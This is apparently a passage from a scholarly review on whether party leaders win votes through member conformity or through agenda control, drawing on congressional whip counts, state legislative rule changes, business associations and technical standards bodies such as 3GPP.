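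More recent work attributes much more to leaders. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi modelled members' ideologies separately from their leaders' control, using votes in Congress from 1927 to 2018. They estimate that leaders' control increasingly caused polarisation in voting, particularly since the 1970s, and that party discipline accounted for about 65% of it in 2018. McCarty and colleagues' data stop in 1998, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real change, but much of it probably comes from the models, because a method without a formal role for parties tends to count lasting discipline as ideology.

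### Cutpoints that should be missing

If gatekeeping works, no successful bill should have a cutpoint between the majority party's median and the floor median. Clinton considers a direct search for such cutpoints the weaker test because it depends on first placing members correctly, and instead checks whether the two medians have the same position when estimated from successful final-passage votes.

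The medians did not coincide in any of the 17 Houses from 1967 to 2000. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1 in each House, the estimated distance between them ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. In the last of these Houses, the estimate from 241 successful votes was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.55. Between 5.9% and 25.6% of the votes had estimated cutpoints in the range where gatekeeping allows none. Leaving out bills that passed under an expedited procedure, or keeping only domestic bills that did not appropriate money, did not change the result. The theory of filibuster and veto pivots failed the same kind of test in all 11 Senates that Clinton examined.

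These percentages are hard to reconcile with the roll counts. On a successful bill, the winning side includes the floor median. If the cutpoint lies between the floor and majority-party medians, the majority party's median member and everyone more extreme must be on the losing side, so most of the party loses. Clinton's percentages imply between 15 and 53 such votes in each Congress, whereas Wiseman and Wright's figures suggest about two majority rolls. Clinton's broader set of votes, which includes conference reports, seems unlikely to explain a difference of this size. More likely, many of the misplaced cutpoints come from votes that a left–right line predicts badly. Clinton warns that the cutpoint estimates are unstable and bases the argument on the distance between the medians.

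Clinton argues that random mistakes would only make the medians harder to tell apart. That is true if every member is equally likely to err, but in the statistical model, members err more often the closer they are to the cutpoint. On a bill with a cutpoint of 20, the member at 30 would err more often than the member at 50. Given enough votes, a researcher could tell the two apart even if gatekeeping had worked perfectly. Snyder and Groseclose rely on this same randomness to locate moderates. Clinton's result is therefore evidence against perfect gatekeeping combined with nearly error-free voting, but it is weaker evidence against perfect gatekeeping if voting is noisy.

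It is also unclear how many misplaced cutpoints would be too many. In the nine-member body without parties, 40% of successful votes would have cutpoints between 30 and 50 if status quos were spread evenly from 0 to 100. A finding of 10% would contradict perfect gatekeeping but fall well below the 40% expected under a free agenda. Clinton acknowledges that perfection may be an unreasonable standard and that scholars have not agreed on a benchmark.

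Clinton's more general argument, which does not depend on these details, is that if agenda control affects which questions reach a vote, it also affects the positions that researchers estimate from those votes. Using those positions to test for agenda control would make the effect hardest to detect where it is strongest. Suppose the coalition blocks every question that would divide the members at 30 and 50, and members vote without error. The two members' voting records are then identical, so a researcher gives them the same score, measures a gap of zero between the medians, and concludes that the coalition had nothing to block.

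The same problem affects tests, such as Chiou and Rothenberg's, that relate the number of laws to the width of a gridlock interval when the interval comes from vote-based scores. Clinton shows that the resulting error can go in either direction, so researchers cannot assume that the true effect is larger than the estimate. Roll rates avoid the scores, but Clinton regards them as crude. Most of the majority party usually supports the bills that pass, which is hardly surprising. An equivalent test of the median voter theorem would always succeed, because a majority votes for every bill that wins under majority rule.

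A better test would need evidence of members' preferences from outside the public record, such as the whip counts in *Unbundling Polarization*.

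## Evidence from private vote counts and changes of rules

Party leaders often ask their members privately how they intend to vote on a bill. The political scientist C. Lawrence Evans collected records of these whip counts from former US House leaders' papers. In *Unbundling Polarization*, Canen and colleagues compare members' answers with the public votes that followed. Their Democratic counts cover 1977 to 1986, when Democrats held the majority, and their Republican counts cover 1977 to 1980.

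On Democratic bills with both a whip count and a floor vote, an average of about 160 Democrats sided with their leaders in the count and 218, a bare majority of the House, did so in the vote. An earlier study of 16 whip counts by Burden and Frisby, which Canen and colleagues cite, also found that most members who switched moved towards their leaders.

### How switches reveal pressure

Suppose the coalition in the nine-member body wants to lower policy from 40 to 30, and its leaders hold a whip count first. The cutpoint is 35, so the members at 10, 20 and 30 say yes and those at 40 and 50 say no. In the vote, the member at 40 switches to yes and the member at 50 does not, and the bill fails by five votes to four. The leaders could win over a member 5 points from the cutpoint but not one 15 points away, so the limit of their influence lies between those distances. With more bills, a researcher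 could narrow that range.

Canen and colleagues estimate this reach for each party in each two-year Congress. For a Democrat whose leaders support a bill that moves policy to the left, their model gives:

probability of yes in the whip count = Φ(c₁ − θ)

probability of yes in the floor vote = Φ((c₂ − θ + y) / √2)

Here θ is the member's ideal point, y is the leaders' reach, and c₁ and c₂ are the cutpoints at the count and at the vote. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a distance into a probability, so a member at the cutpoint has a 50% chance of saying yes in the count. The √2 allows for personal considerations that arise between the two stages.

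News before the vote can change everybody's mind and move the cutpoint. Canen and colleagues assume that, over many bills, such shifts help the leaders as often as they hurt them, so they attribute any lasting drift towards the leaders to pressure.

Public votes alone cannot separate party pressure from a member's own position, because reach and ideal point enter the second equation only as y − θ. A Democrat at −1 whose leaders have a reach of 0.5 therefore votes exactly like a Democrat at −1.5 who feels no pressure. This is Krehbiel's objection in algebraic form. The whip count makes it possible to separate the two because the first equation contains θ without y.

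Scores based only on votes therefore place Democrats too far left and Republicans too far right, in each case by the distance that party's leaders can move its members' votes. The next table separates the two parts of the distance between the party medians.

| Congress | Distance before pressure | Distance added by pressure | Share due to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 1.395 | 0.725 | 34.2% |
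| 1979–80 | 1.473 | 0.899 | 37.9% |
| 1981–82 | 1.554 | 0.848 | 35.3% |
| 1983–84 | 1.615 | 1.258 | 43.8% |
| 1985–86 | 1.698 | 1.305 | 43.5% |

Canen and colleagues attribute an average of about 40% of the polarisation in votes to parties. By the figures in the table, party pressure also accounts for about two thirds of the growth in polarisation between the first Congress and the last. Most of that growth was among Democrats, whose leaders' reach rose from 0.38 to 0.87, while the Republican leaders' reach rose from 0.34 to 0.44. House Democrats had given their leaders more control over committee seats and the agenda in the 1970s, so the timing fits Aldrich and Rohde's theory.

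The share depends on which votes the estimate includes and how it treats them. If leaders leave lopsided votes alone, as Snyder and Groseclose assumed, the average over the five Congresses falls from 39% to 33%. Using only votes on final passage raises it to 48%. This higher figure fits poorly with Cox and McCubbins's expectation that members conform mainly on procedural votes. But it does not show that leaders press harder on final passage than on the procedural votes that matter most to them, because the full set of votes includes thousands of amendments and motions, many of them minor.

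### Whether members tell their whips the truth

These estimates rely on members answering truthfully on average. Some members may exaggerate their doubts to get a favour, while others may hide them to avoid an argument. These errors may cancel out, but if most wavering members exaggerate, the estimate of pressure is too high.

Evans gives several reasons to trust members' answers. Members deal with the same leaders year after year and have reputations to protect. Leaders know their members' districts well, which makes them hard to fool, and they base decisions on the counts. Canen and colleagues add a formal argument that one answer among many cannot change the leaders' estimate, so nobody gains by lying. This argument is less convincing when a vote is close and the leaders are bargaining with a few moderates individually.

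Evans also argues that strategic answers may not matter, because a member who will oppose a bill without a concession does oppose it until the concession is made. This is reasonable, but it affects how to interpret a switch. Canen and colleagues' measure of pressure includes favours as well as persuasion, so some members who switched may have been content with the bargain, as in Krehbiel and colleagues' model. The 40% is therefore the effect of everything leaders do to win individual votes, and only part of it comes from members obeying against their own wishes.

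A larger problem is how to classify members who give no clear answer. Only 12.5% of the responses were "no" or "leaning no". Another 30.5% came from members who were undecided, did not respond or expected to be absent, and Canen and colleagues count all of these as "no". They point out that the question usually asks whether a member will support the leaders, and that, according to Evans, members often avoided answering when they did not want to.

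Still, some undecided members must simply have made up their minds. Canen and colleagues count them as a "no" at the start, so they can only stay there or move towards the leaders, and this error does not cancel out. There were about 270 House Democrats in these years, and 30% of them is about 80 members, more than the 58 who came over to the leaders on an average bill. All four alternative versions that Canen and colleagues report keep this classification. Their model predicts only 63% of whip-count answers correctly, compared with 85.5% of floor votes. Guessing that every member would support the leaders would be right about 54% of the time.

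The whip counts are therefore better evidence that leaders win votes than of exactly how many they win.

### Estimating pressure from votes alone

Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, based their estimate of about 65% for party discipline in 2018 on a model of voting with several policy dimensions, because comprehensive whip counts do not exist for most of the years they study.

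The earlier study had already noted that leaders of the two parties sometimes push in the same direction, which provides information without the need for private records. Suppose the coalition's typical member is at 30 and the typical outsider is at 75, 45 points apart. Suppose also that the coalition's leaders can shift their members by 10 points and the outsiders' leaders can shift theirs by 5.

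| Direction in which leaders push | Coalition appears at | Outsiders appear at | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Both right | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Both left | 20 | 70 | 50 |

A researcher who sees only the last column can average 40 and 50 to recover the true distance of 45. The extra 15 points when the leaders push their members apart are the total pressure. This works only if the parties' members are as far apart on questions that unite their leaders as on questions that divide them. If they are closer together on the first kind, the researcher will mistake agreement for an absence of pressure and overstate discipline on the second. Allowing several policy dimensions should reduce this problem, but an estimate without whip counts still depends more on its model than one with them. The rise from about 40% to 65% is in line with the trend in the first study, although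 some of it may come from the change of method.

### Bills that leaders leave alone

Whip counts also provide evidence about the agenda, because leaders sometimes count votes and then drop the bill. In early 2017, for example, Republican leaders repeatedly counted support for repealing the Affordable Care Act without holding a vote. In Canen and colleagues' model, a party leaves an existing policy alone if it is already close to the party's median, since the gain would not justify the floor time. If the policy is somewhat further away, leaders count votes first so they can drop the bill if the count is discouraging. If it is even further away, they hold a vote without counting first.

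Canen and colleagues estimate that, of every 100 issues the Democrats could have taken up, the party never pursued 7, took 86 straight to the floor and held whip counts on the other 7. It dropped 2 of the issues on which it had counted votes and brought the other 5 to a vote.

The evidence for dropped bills is fairly direct. Canen and colleagues list 315 whip counts by the two parties, and 102 of them have no matching floor vote. Some of the 102 may concern bills that leaders rewrote so heavily that Evans could not match the new version to the old count.

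Nobody can observe the issues that leaders never pursued, so Canen and colleagues infer their number by assuming that status quo policies follow a normal distribution and estimating how much of it is missing from the record. In their 2018 draft, the missing share was below 1% in each of the first three Congresses they studied and 25% in the fourth. In the 2019 version, it is between 5% and 11% in all four. The average is about 7% in both, but the estimates for individual Congresses are not very secure because they changed so much between drafts.

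The 7% also does not measure negative agenda control as Cox and McCubbins describe it. In the nine-member body, the coalition's leaders might leave a policy of 32 alone because a move of two points is not worth a day of debate. Under negative control, they leave a policy of 40 alone because an open vote would raise it to 50. Canen and colleagues' model includes only the first motive. Either party may get the chance to propose, and the majority has no veto over the minority's proposals. If Democrats did obstruct Republican proposals, this could appear in the model only indirectly, as a higher cost of proposing for Republicans, who left about 15% of issues alone. The 7% and the 40% therefore cannot be added or compared as shares of party influence.

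The 394 final-passage votes on which the two parties' leaders disagreed give a more useful figure for agenda control. Canen and colleagues classify 94% of the bills in these votes as Democratic proposals based on how the leaders voted, so in effect Democratic leaders supported nearly all of them. Among all votes, including amendments and motions, the Democratic share was only 47%. The majority was much better at keeping unwelcome bills from a final vote than at keeping unwelcome amendments off the floor.

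### What would have passed without pressure

Canen and colleagues also use their model to estimate how members would have voted on well-known bills if neither party had pressed anyone.

| Bill | Actual yes votes | Model, with pressure | Model, without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt limit increase, 1977–78 (H.R. 9290) | 221 | 242 | 185 |
| Panama Canal Treaty, 1979 | 224 | 243 | 180 |
| Social Security Amendments, 1983 | 282 | 299 | 230 |
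| Ban on aid to the Contras in Nicaragua, 1984 | 294 | 279 | 343 |

Without pressure, the first two bills would probably have failed. The ban on Contra aid would have gained votes, because many Republicans were close to the cutpoint and their leaders were pressing them to oppose it. The model is not precise enough for very close votes. For the 1981 tax cut, it predicts 329 yes votes, but the actual number was 284.

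These estimates hold the bills fixed, but leaders who could not press their members might have proposed different ones. When proposals can also change in the model, removing pressure lowers a Democratic proposal's chance of passing by about 5 percentage points from 43% and raises a Republican proposal's chance by about 4 points from 22%. The content of the proposals hardly changes. Moving the two parties' preferences further apart leaves the chance of passage about the same but shifts proposals by 6% to 15% of the distance between the party medians. In these years, pressure mainly affected whether a bill passed, while members' preferences mainly affected what leaders proposed.

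### When a legislature changes its rules

A change in a legislature's rules can reveal blocking that whip counts miss, because the majority's powers change while the voters and many of the legislators stay the same. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner, 2023) describes a study by Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010) of two states that changed whether every bill was guaranteed a vote in committee, and a vote on the floor if the committee passed it. In both states, the majority party's roll rate was higher when these guarantees were in place.

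If conformity were complete, the guarantees should have made no difference, because a fully disciplined majority can defeat any bill it dislikes. With partial discipline, they should matter for only some policies. Suppose the coalition's leaders can win over members up to 10 points from the cutpoint, and a new rule forces every question to an open vote.

- If the status quo is 40, the proposal to raise it to 50 has a cutpoint of 45. The member at 50 is only 5 points away and stays with the leaders, so the proposal fails by five votes to four.
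- If the status quo is 20, the cutpoint is 35. The member at 50 is now 15 points away and votes with the outsiders, so the proposal passes by five votes to four.

By the same calculation, discipline can protect any status quo from 30 to 50, but only agenda control can protect those between 10 and 30. The higher roll rates in the two states are therefore evidence that their majorities had been using agenda control, and that discipline could not fully replace it. These roll rates and the switches after whip counts together suggest that American legislative parties use both discipline and agenda control.

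Comparisons between states support the same conclusion, although states differ in many ways besides their rules. Anzia and Jackman (2013) used data from all 50 states for 1999 and 2000 and found that majorities had lower roll rates where they determined who sat on committees and where committees could block bills. Jackman (2014) found that gatekeeping was weaker where the whole floor had to approve committee members or could remove a bill from committee by petition.

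But rules cannot be the whole explanation. Shor and Kistner's own data cover 687,415 floor votes in all 50 states from 2011 to 2023. The average roll rate was 1.6% for Republican majorities and 0.4% for Democratic ones, and the gap usually remains when they compare parties within the same state. In the New Hampshire House, the majority's roll rate was 4.5% under Republicans, fell to 0.9% when Democrats took over for 2013 and 2014, and rose to 20% after Republicans returned.

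Republican majorities also had to defeat more unwelcome bills on the floor, which suggests that their committees let more of them through. A party that holds every office that controls the agenda can still fail to use that control if some of its members will not cooperate.

Shor and Kistner also find that, as a state's parties polarise, the majority party suffers more rolls but passes more of the measures it supports. Aldrich and Rohde's theory predicts the majority's greater success in passing measures. The increase in rolls fits Wiseman and Wright's results, which suggested that the majority party's negative control in the US House is imperfect.

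### A Senate majority that changed with a death

Changes in membership can provide a similar test. *Supplementary Materials for Crossing Over*, the appendix to Napolio and Grose's article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes the Senate of 1953 and 1954, in which nine senators died. The parties were so evenly matched that one death could change which had more seats. Meanwhile, Republicans kept control of the committees, and neither the president nor the House majority changed.

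The death of the Republican senator Dwight Griswold on April 12, 1954 left Democrats with 48 seats to the Republicans' 47. In the following weeks, Democrats killed a revision of the 1947 labour relations law and a bill on transport rates by sending both back to committee. Nearly all Democrats voted for these motions and nearly all Republicans against them. Napolio and Grose conclude that a party with a majority on the floor can exercise negative agenda control even when its opponents run the committees.

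The dates weaken this example. Griswold's Republican successor took the seat on April 26, so the parties were back to 48 seats each. Napolio and Grose treat the same split earlier in the year as Republican control, but they class the Senate as Democratic until another death on May 12, even though the vice president was a Republican both times. The two weeks in which Democrats clearly had more seats contained too few votes to analyse. One death also removes only one vote, so it can explain a result only if the margin was that small or if other senators changed how they voted.

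Even with a clear majority, the Democrats could send a bill back to committee only if nearly all of them voted for the motion. Without a private record of their intentions, nobody can tell whether they all wanted the bills to fail or some of them gave way to their leaders.

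## Evidence from business associations and standards bodies

Most research on alliances of firms is about who steers them, and few researchers designed their studies to test conformity against agenda control. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, 2025) reviews this work and distinguishes representative alliances from controlled ones. The two kinds may serve different interests. Either conformity or agenda control could produce a controlled alliance.

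A record of the questions an alliance dropped, as well as those it pursued, would be evidence of agenda control, and members acting differently than they would have alone would be evidence of conformity. Business associations publish little evidence of either. Standards bodies, where firms agree on technical rules so that their products work together, keep drafts, correspondence and votes, so they are closer to the legislatures for which political scientists built the two models.

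### Voting rules, dues and board seats

In *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) began with 2,532 American business associations in a published directory and found tax filings from 2010 to 2020 for 1,695 of them. The filings name board members and senior staff but usually omit their employers, so Egerod and colleagues looked the names up in a database of company directors and managers. In the median association, they could link only about 4% of the entries to a publicly traded company. They also asked the Internal Revenue Service for the governing documents of 328 randomly chosen associations and received 112 sets.

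| Who votes | Share of associations |
|---|---|
| Each member has one vote | 46% |
| Each full member has one vote, but other classes of member have none | 22% |
| Every member sits on the board and has one vote | 9% |
| Votes depend on a member's size or payments | 10% |
| Only board members vote, and other members have no say | 6% |

The missing documents are not a random subset, so the percentages are better evidence of the range of rules than of how common each one is. Still, about three quarters of these associations give their full members equal votes. Unequal votes can move the coalition median without changing anyone's preferences. In the earlier example, five firms prefer to test products for 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 days, and the median is 40. If the 10-day firm had three votes and the others one each, the median would be 20. The US Chamber of Commerce's model bylaws include an option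 for local chambers to let a member buy up to ten votes.

Members' financial contributions are less equal than their votes. About 87% of the associations with data on dues charge some members more than others, and in the median association the highest rate is 3.8 times the lowest. A member that pays a large share of the budget can threaten to leave, regardless of the bylaws.

Large firms are also much more likely to have someone on the board. Among publicly traded companies, those with a board seat typically have about 16 times the assets of those without, or about 8.5 times when Egerod and colleagues compare firms in the same industry. In a given year, about 38% of the firms with a seat lobby the federal government, compared with about 8% of those without. But a board of large firms may still do what the members want. Small firms may agree with large ones, or may elect them because large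 firms have staff to spare.

### When a firm that lobbies joins the board

Egerod and colleagues tested whether board seats affect what an association does by examining what happened after a company with a history of lobbying joined a board. They measured whether the association itself lobbied the federal government in a given year, which only about 10% do.

The researchers first used the years in which an association had no such company on its board to estimate how likely each association was to lobby and how lobbying by all associations changed from year to year. They used these estimates to predict how likely an association would have been to lobby if the company had never joined. Suppose 10% of a group of associations lobbied before the companies joined, and the general trend was upward by one percentage point. The predicted rate afterwards would be 11%, so if 14% lobbied, the estimated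 effect of the newcomers would be three percentage points.

Associations lobbied more after such a company arrived, though the estimated increase was at most a few percentage points in the main results. The increase was concentrated where the newcomer was large for its industry and where the board had low turnover, which Egerod and colleagues treat as a sign of oligarchy. In the main results, it did not depend on how unequal the dues were, but when associations were matched to lobbying records automatically, large firms appeared to have more effect where dues were steeply tiered.

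Associations showed no unusual trend before a lobbying company joined them. This makes it less likely that they were already becoming more political, but an association that had just decided to lobby could still have recruited a company for that reason. Egerod and colleagues accept that such selection, or the newcomer's knowledge of lobbying, might explain part of the result.

The measure of turnover is a bigger problem. An association counts as having low turnover if at least one identifiable company stays on its board over four years, and that company can be the newcomer. The low-turnover group therefore probably contains more cases where the lobbying company stayed. Even if an association is otherwise democratic, a company that sits on its board for four years has more time to change the association's policy than one that leaves after a year, so the result could reflect length of service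 as much as oligarchy.

If the newcomers did cause the change, it looks more like agenda control than conformity, because the association took up a new activity and no member had to alter its conduct. But ordinary voting could have the same effect. If four members of a seven-member board oppose lobbying and a supporter replaces one of them, the board then favours lobbying by four votes to three, even though every member has equal influence. Distinguishing these cases would require a record of the board's votes and proposals.

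Staff may also control the agenda. In at least one four-year span, 72% of associations kept the same chief executive, while 47% kept half their board. Over ten years, the figures were 27% and 3%. Egerod and colleagues mention Alyssa Katz's argument that Tom Donohue used the US Chamber of Commerce, which he ran for many years, to promote his own political views, but they doubt that he controlled it so completely.

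### Removing members and repeating votes

An association's leaders can also change its median by choosing its members. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a lobbying group for large American financial companies, decided to keep only Visa, Mastercard and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. The 37 firms forced out had about two months' notice and included the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's next chairman. Egerod and colleagues put these firms at nearly half the membership, but American Banker's *New bank lobbying group excludes Goldman and Morgan Stanley* gives a total of about 100 members, which would make the share closer to a third.

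If the leaders of the nine-member body with ideal points from 10 to 90 expel the four highest members, the median falls from 50 to 30, although none of the remaining five has changed position. In the product-testing example, by contrast, firms left because they disliked the rule. A majority party in the House cannot expel its opponents from the chamber.

A shift in the Roundtable's median is an inference, since nobody has measured its members' positions, but a comment from one member supports it. William Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, told American Banker that under the old membership "you couldn't pick anything that was controversial" without angering half the group. Cox and McCubbins would expect this of partners who disagree. The Roundtable then merged with the Clearing House Association, another bank group, to form the Bank Policy Institute. According to *Merged financial industry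 associations unveil new group* (Williams, 2018), the new body concentrated on the regulation of banks' safety and its effects on lending and innovation.

PYMNTS's *New Bank Trade Group Excludes Goldman, Morgan Stanley And Credit Suisse* reports that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase argued against admitting those three firms to the group, mainly because they specialised in underwriting and trading securities. A narrower membership makes agreement easier but, as some insiders pointed out, weakens the group's claim to represent an industry. The excluded firms could also keep lobbying through other groups.

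A 1962 dispute in the US Chamber of Commerce more closely resembles agenda control in the legislative models. The Chamber's board supported President Kennedy's bill to lower trade barriers but opposed its aid to firms and workers hurt by imports. This position needed the approval of about 1,000 delegates at the annual meeting. Protectionists objected that they could not vote on the Chamber's general support for lower tariffs. If the delegates rejected the board's text, an earlier resolution for freer trade would stay in force, so the Chamber could still support the bill but could no longer oppose the aid.

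The board limited the delegates' choices, but they still voted the text down twice. The text passed on a third vote, when, one delegate complained, the room was half empty. Limiting the choices had not been enough, so the board also needed its control over the timing. Delegates who left before the third vote may have changed the result without anyone being persuaded or disciplined. Egerod and colleagues, who reconstruct the meeting from news reports, argue that the Chamber's support was pivotal to the bill.

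The National Association of Manufacturers, which took no position on the bill, changed its politics soon afterwards. Several of its presidents in the 1950s belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group. By 1964 executives from multinational companies had replaced the old conservatives on its executive committee, and the association began teaching employers how to comply with the Civil Rights Act. Most of its members were still smaller manufacturers with conservative views. The historian Jennifer Delton, whose account Egerod and colleagues summarise, attributes the change to an alliance between the association's managers and large companies. A change only at the top should not have shifted the association's position so much if it had been following its median member.

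### From spending to control

Barnett (2013), in *One Voice, But Whose Voice?*, examined industry associations' budgets for signs of control by large firms. Spending by 148 major industry associations rose when the four largest firms in the industry became less profitable, but was unrelated to the industry's overall profitability. Barnett infers that large firms control the associations' agendas and may use them for their own purposes.

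Suppose an industry association has one large member that earns $50 million and four small ones that earn $10 million each. The large firm's profit then falls to $30 million, while each small firm's rises to $15 million. Total profit is still $90 million, and four of the five members are better off. If the association now spends more, it is probably not responding to a problem that most of its members share.

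Dues do not obviously explain the pattern either. Where dues depend on a firm's sales, a bad year for the largest firms should reduce an association's income and make it harder to spend more. But a new regulation might hit the largest firms first and threaten the rest later, in which case higher spending could serve every member. Large firms might also cut their own lobbying staff in a bad year and pay the association to do the work. Either could happen without the large firms controlling what the association does for its other members.

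The comparison with the whole industry is also an imperfect test of whether an association follows its median member. Large firms account for much of an industry's profit, so the total can fall while the median firm does well. The median member's own profits would be a better comparison.

An association's budget also covers much more than politics. In Egerod and colleagues' data, federal lobbying averages about 1% of an association's budget, and the median association spends nothing on it. Additional spending might therefore go to conferences, market research or advertising. Barnett's result is reasonable evidence that associations attend more to their largest members than to the rest. It would be better evidence of agenda control if it included what the money bought and which requests from smaller members the association turned down. The result does not clearly bear on conformity, because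 it covers associations' spending, not their members' behavior.

### Emails and ballots in a standards body

*Competition–cooperation interplay during multifirm technology coordination* (Ranganathan, Ghosh and Rosenkopf, 2018) draws on much better records. It studies 115 firms over 14 years in three subcommittees that set standards for connecting disks, printers and other devices to computers. Each firm had one vote, whatever its size. Even when a ballot passed, the subcommittee had to address the objections of firms that had voted against it.

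The firms' representatives discussed proposals by email, and Ranganathan and colleagues used software to count positive and negative words in 31,406 messages. They expected a firm's tone to depend on how a common standard would affect its business. A standard lets customers combine products from different suppliers, which threatens a firm that sells a complete set of its own products but helps one in a crowded market.

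The emails fit this reasoning. Among firms whose patents overlapped heavily with other members', those with broad product ranges wrote less positively about the standard, while those with more direct competitors wrote more positively. Krehbiel's warning about parties therefore also applies to standards bodies, because firms may support the same standard only because their interests are alike.

Ranganathan and colleagues measured consensus on each of the 254 ballots by adding up the squared shares of yes, yes with comments, abstain and no votes. In a vote of ten firms, the score is 1 if all vote yes and 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 if seven vote yes and three vote no.

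Consensus was higher when some firms were much more influential than others, as measured by their positions in a network of earlier alliances. A one-standard-deviation increase in this inequality was associated with a 0.32-standard-deviation increase in consensus. The corresponding figure for inequality in firms' experience of working in large alliances was 0.47. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that a few central firms can organise a compromise, whereas several equally powerful firms tend to block one another.

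They attribute both results to the ballots that followed more negative discussion, but their estimates only partly support this. The coefficient for unequal influence is 0.37 in the more contentious half of the ballots and 0.64 in the other half, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The coefficient for unequal experience is 0.37 in the contentious half and −1.12 in the other, so unequal experience went with less agreement when discussion was less negative.

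Smaller firms that join a consensus around a powerful firm may be deferring to it, which is different from acting as the median member would. The powerful firm may also give way. Ranganathan and colleagues cite Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading computer maker, which withdrew its own proposal for the Ethernet networking standard so that discussions could proceed.

Revisions make the votes even harder to interpret. Suppose the status quo is 70 and a sponsor proposes 30. A firm at 60 objects, because 70 is much closer to what it wants. The sponsor changes the proposal to 52, and the firm votes yes, because 52 is slightly closer than 70. The record contains an objection followed by a vote in favour, as it would if the firm had yielded to pressure, but the firm followed its own preferences both times.

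### Who sets the agenda for mobile standards

The Third Generation Partnership Project, or 3GPP, has written standards for mobile telephone networks since 1998. Leiponen (2005) reports in *Clubs and Standards* that at least four members must support a proposed new feature before a working group will put it on the agenda. Only 58 of more than 300 members joined any of these supporting coalitions, and a few large companies such as Ericsson, Motorola and Siemens joined the most.

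Large equipment makers also belonged to dozens of smaller industry clubs. Leiponen suggests that they used the clubs to settle technical questions and gather support before a proposal reached 3GPP, which would make it hard for opponents to reopen them there. If so, the clubs gave these firms an informal kind of positive agenda control, though it was weaker than a closed rule in Congress because other firms could still object or request changes.

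In a sample of 122 members, firms that belonged to more outside clubs chaired more working groups and had a larger share of their change requests approved. Leiponen's estimates imply that each additional club membership was associated with about 25% more chairmanships, after adjusting for size, patents, private alliances and other characteristics. Chairs can steer a discussion, although they are supposed to be fair and members choose them partly for their skill in running meetings. Because the study compares different firms rather than following them over time, it cannot establish that the clubs created the influence. A firm with a lot at stake would probably both join more clubs and seek more chairmanships.

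The four-supporter rule is a weak form of gatekeeping. Any four firms can put a question on the agenda that hundreds of others would rather avoid, whereas under negative agenda control a majority could keep it off. Many firms may stay out of the coalitions because they lack the engineers to draft a standard or because they attend mainly to learn. Bar and Leiponen (2013), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, also found that firms were more likely to join a drafting committee when their technology differed from the proposer's. These committees look more like teams with complementary skills than blocs of like-minded firms.

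Bar and Leiponen studied 64 standard-setting committees between 2000 and 2003, but they could not observe committees that failed to form. Their data would therefore miss cases where leading firms quietly kept a committee from forming by refusing to support a rival's idea. Studies of Congress also miss proposals that were dropped this early.

Gupta (2013), in *The process and data behind standard setting in wireless communications*, argues that large participants do not control 3GPP. The paper is a preliminary draft by an employee of Qualcomm, which has a large interest in the patents these standards use. It explains that any firm can object to a proposal, and the sponsor then revises it and tries again. If this fails, the chair can call a vote, and the proposal needs at least 71% to pass. In the nine-member body, that would mean seven votes, and no policy between 30 and 70 could change. Under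 this rule, a sizeable minority can block a proposal even if the largest firms support it.

Gupta's main evidence is that working groups approved proposals from the ten most active contributors at about the same rate as everyone else's. This is some evidence against favouritism, but the ten could still have much more influence than the others. Suppose the ten firms submit 800 of 1,000 proposals and the groups approve 31% of proposals from every source. The ten firms would then have written 248 of the 310 that pass. Firms also choose what to submit, so a small firm might offer only ideas that it knows the leading firms will accept.

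Leiponen's finding about change requests may be compatible with Gupta's, because Leiponen compared firms by their outside connections, Gupta compared them by how much they submitted, and the data come from different years. Leiponen also found that larger firms did not consistently get a higher share of their requests approved.

Proposals that never got a decision would be more informative about agenda control. Of nearly 184,000 documents submitted to the radio working groups from 2005 to 2012, the groups rejected 9% and postponed or did not take up another 15%. Chairs schedule the discussions, so if they postponed rivals' proposals more often than those of their own firms or allies, after allowing for subject and date of submission, that would be fairly direct evidence of negative agenda control. The 15% figure alone is not such evidence, because a busy meeting can run out of time.

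Gupta also finds that proposals tend to gain sponsors as firms revise them, and that proposals with more sponsors are more likely to pass. This pattern looks more like compromise than conformity or agenda control. It would be evidence of conformity only if firms sponsored proposals that, even after revision, left them worse off than no change.

### When market power offsets votes

The number of votes a group of firms has may also be a poor guide to how much it gains from a standard. In *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, Spulber (2016) models firms that vote on a standard and then compete in the market it creates. A large group has more votes than a small one, but it has less bargaining power in the market, and competition among its members reduces their profits.

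For example, suppose two suppliers can each make one part, and ten producers can each assemble one part into a product. A good standard makes each product worth $10, and a poor one makes it worth $8. The producers bid for the two parts until they make no profit under either standard, so they do not mind which one is chosen. The suppliers earn $10 each under the good standard and $8 under the poor one, so they vote for the good one. The producers have five times as many votes but no reason to oppose it.

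Spulber, who acknowledges research support from Qualcomm, concludes that standards bodies choose efficient standards under a wide range of conditions. When some members own patents that the standard requires, the result can depend on the voting rule. The model suggests that firms may also vote together because they expect the market to divide the gains in a way that leaves none of them with a reason to object.

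Agenda control can still cause harm. Spulber finds that when members of the same group disagree, a majority still prefers the efficient standard, but a minority may lose from it. If that minority controls the agenda, it has a reason to prevent a vote on the standard. The firms with broad product ranges in Ranganathan and colleagues' study could be in this position, since a common standard threatens their existing advantage.

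### Records that could separate the models

A stronger test would follow each firm and each proposal from first draft to final decision. When a firm objects early, the records should differ depending on whether the outcome came from conformity, agenda control or compromise.

| Mechanism | What happens to the proposal | What the objecting firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | It reaches a vote with the disputed part unchanged | Votes yes although it still prefers the status quo |
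| Agenda control | Leaders delay or drop it, or bring it up without allowing changes | Votes as it prefers if there is a vote |
| Compromise | Its sponsor changes the disputed part | Votes yes because it prefers the new version |

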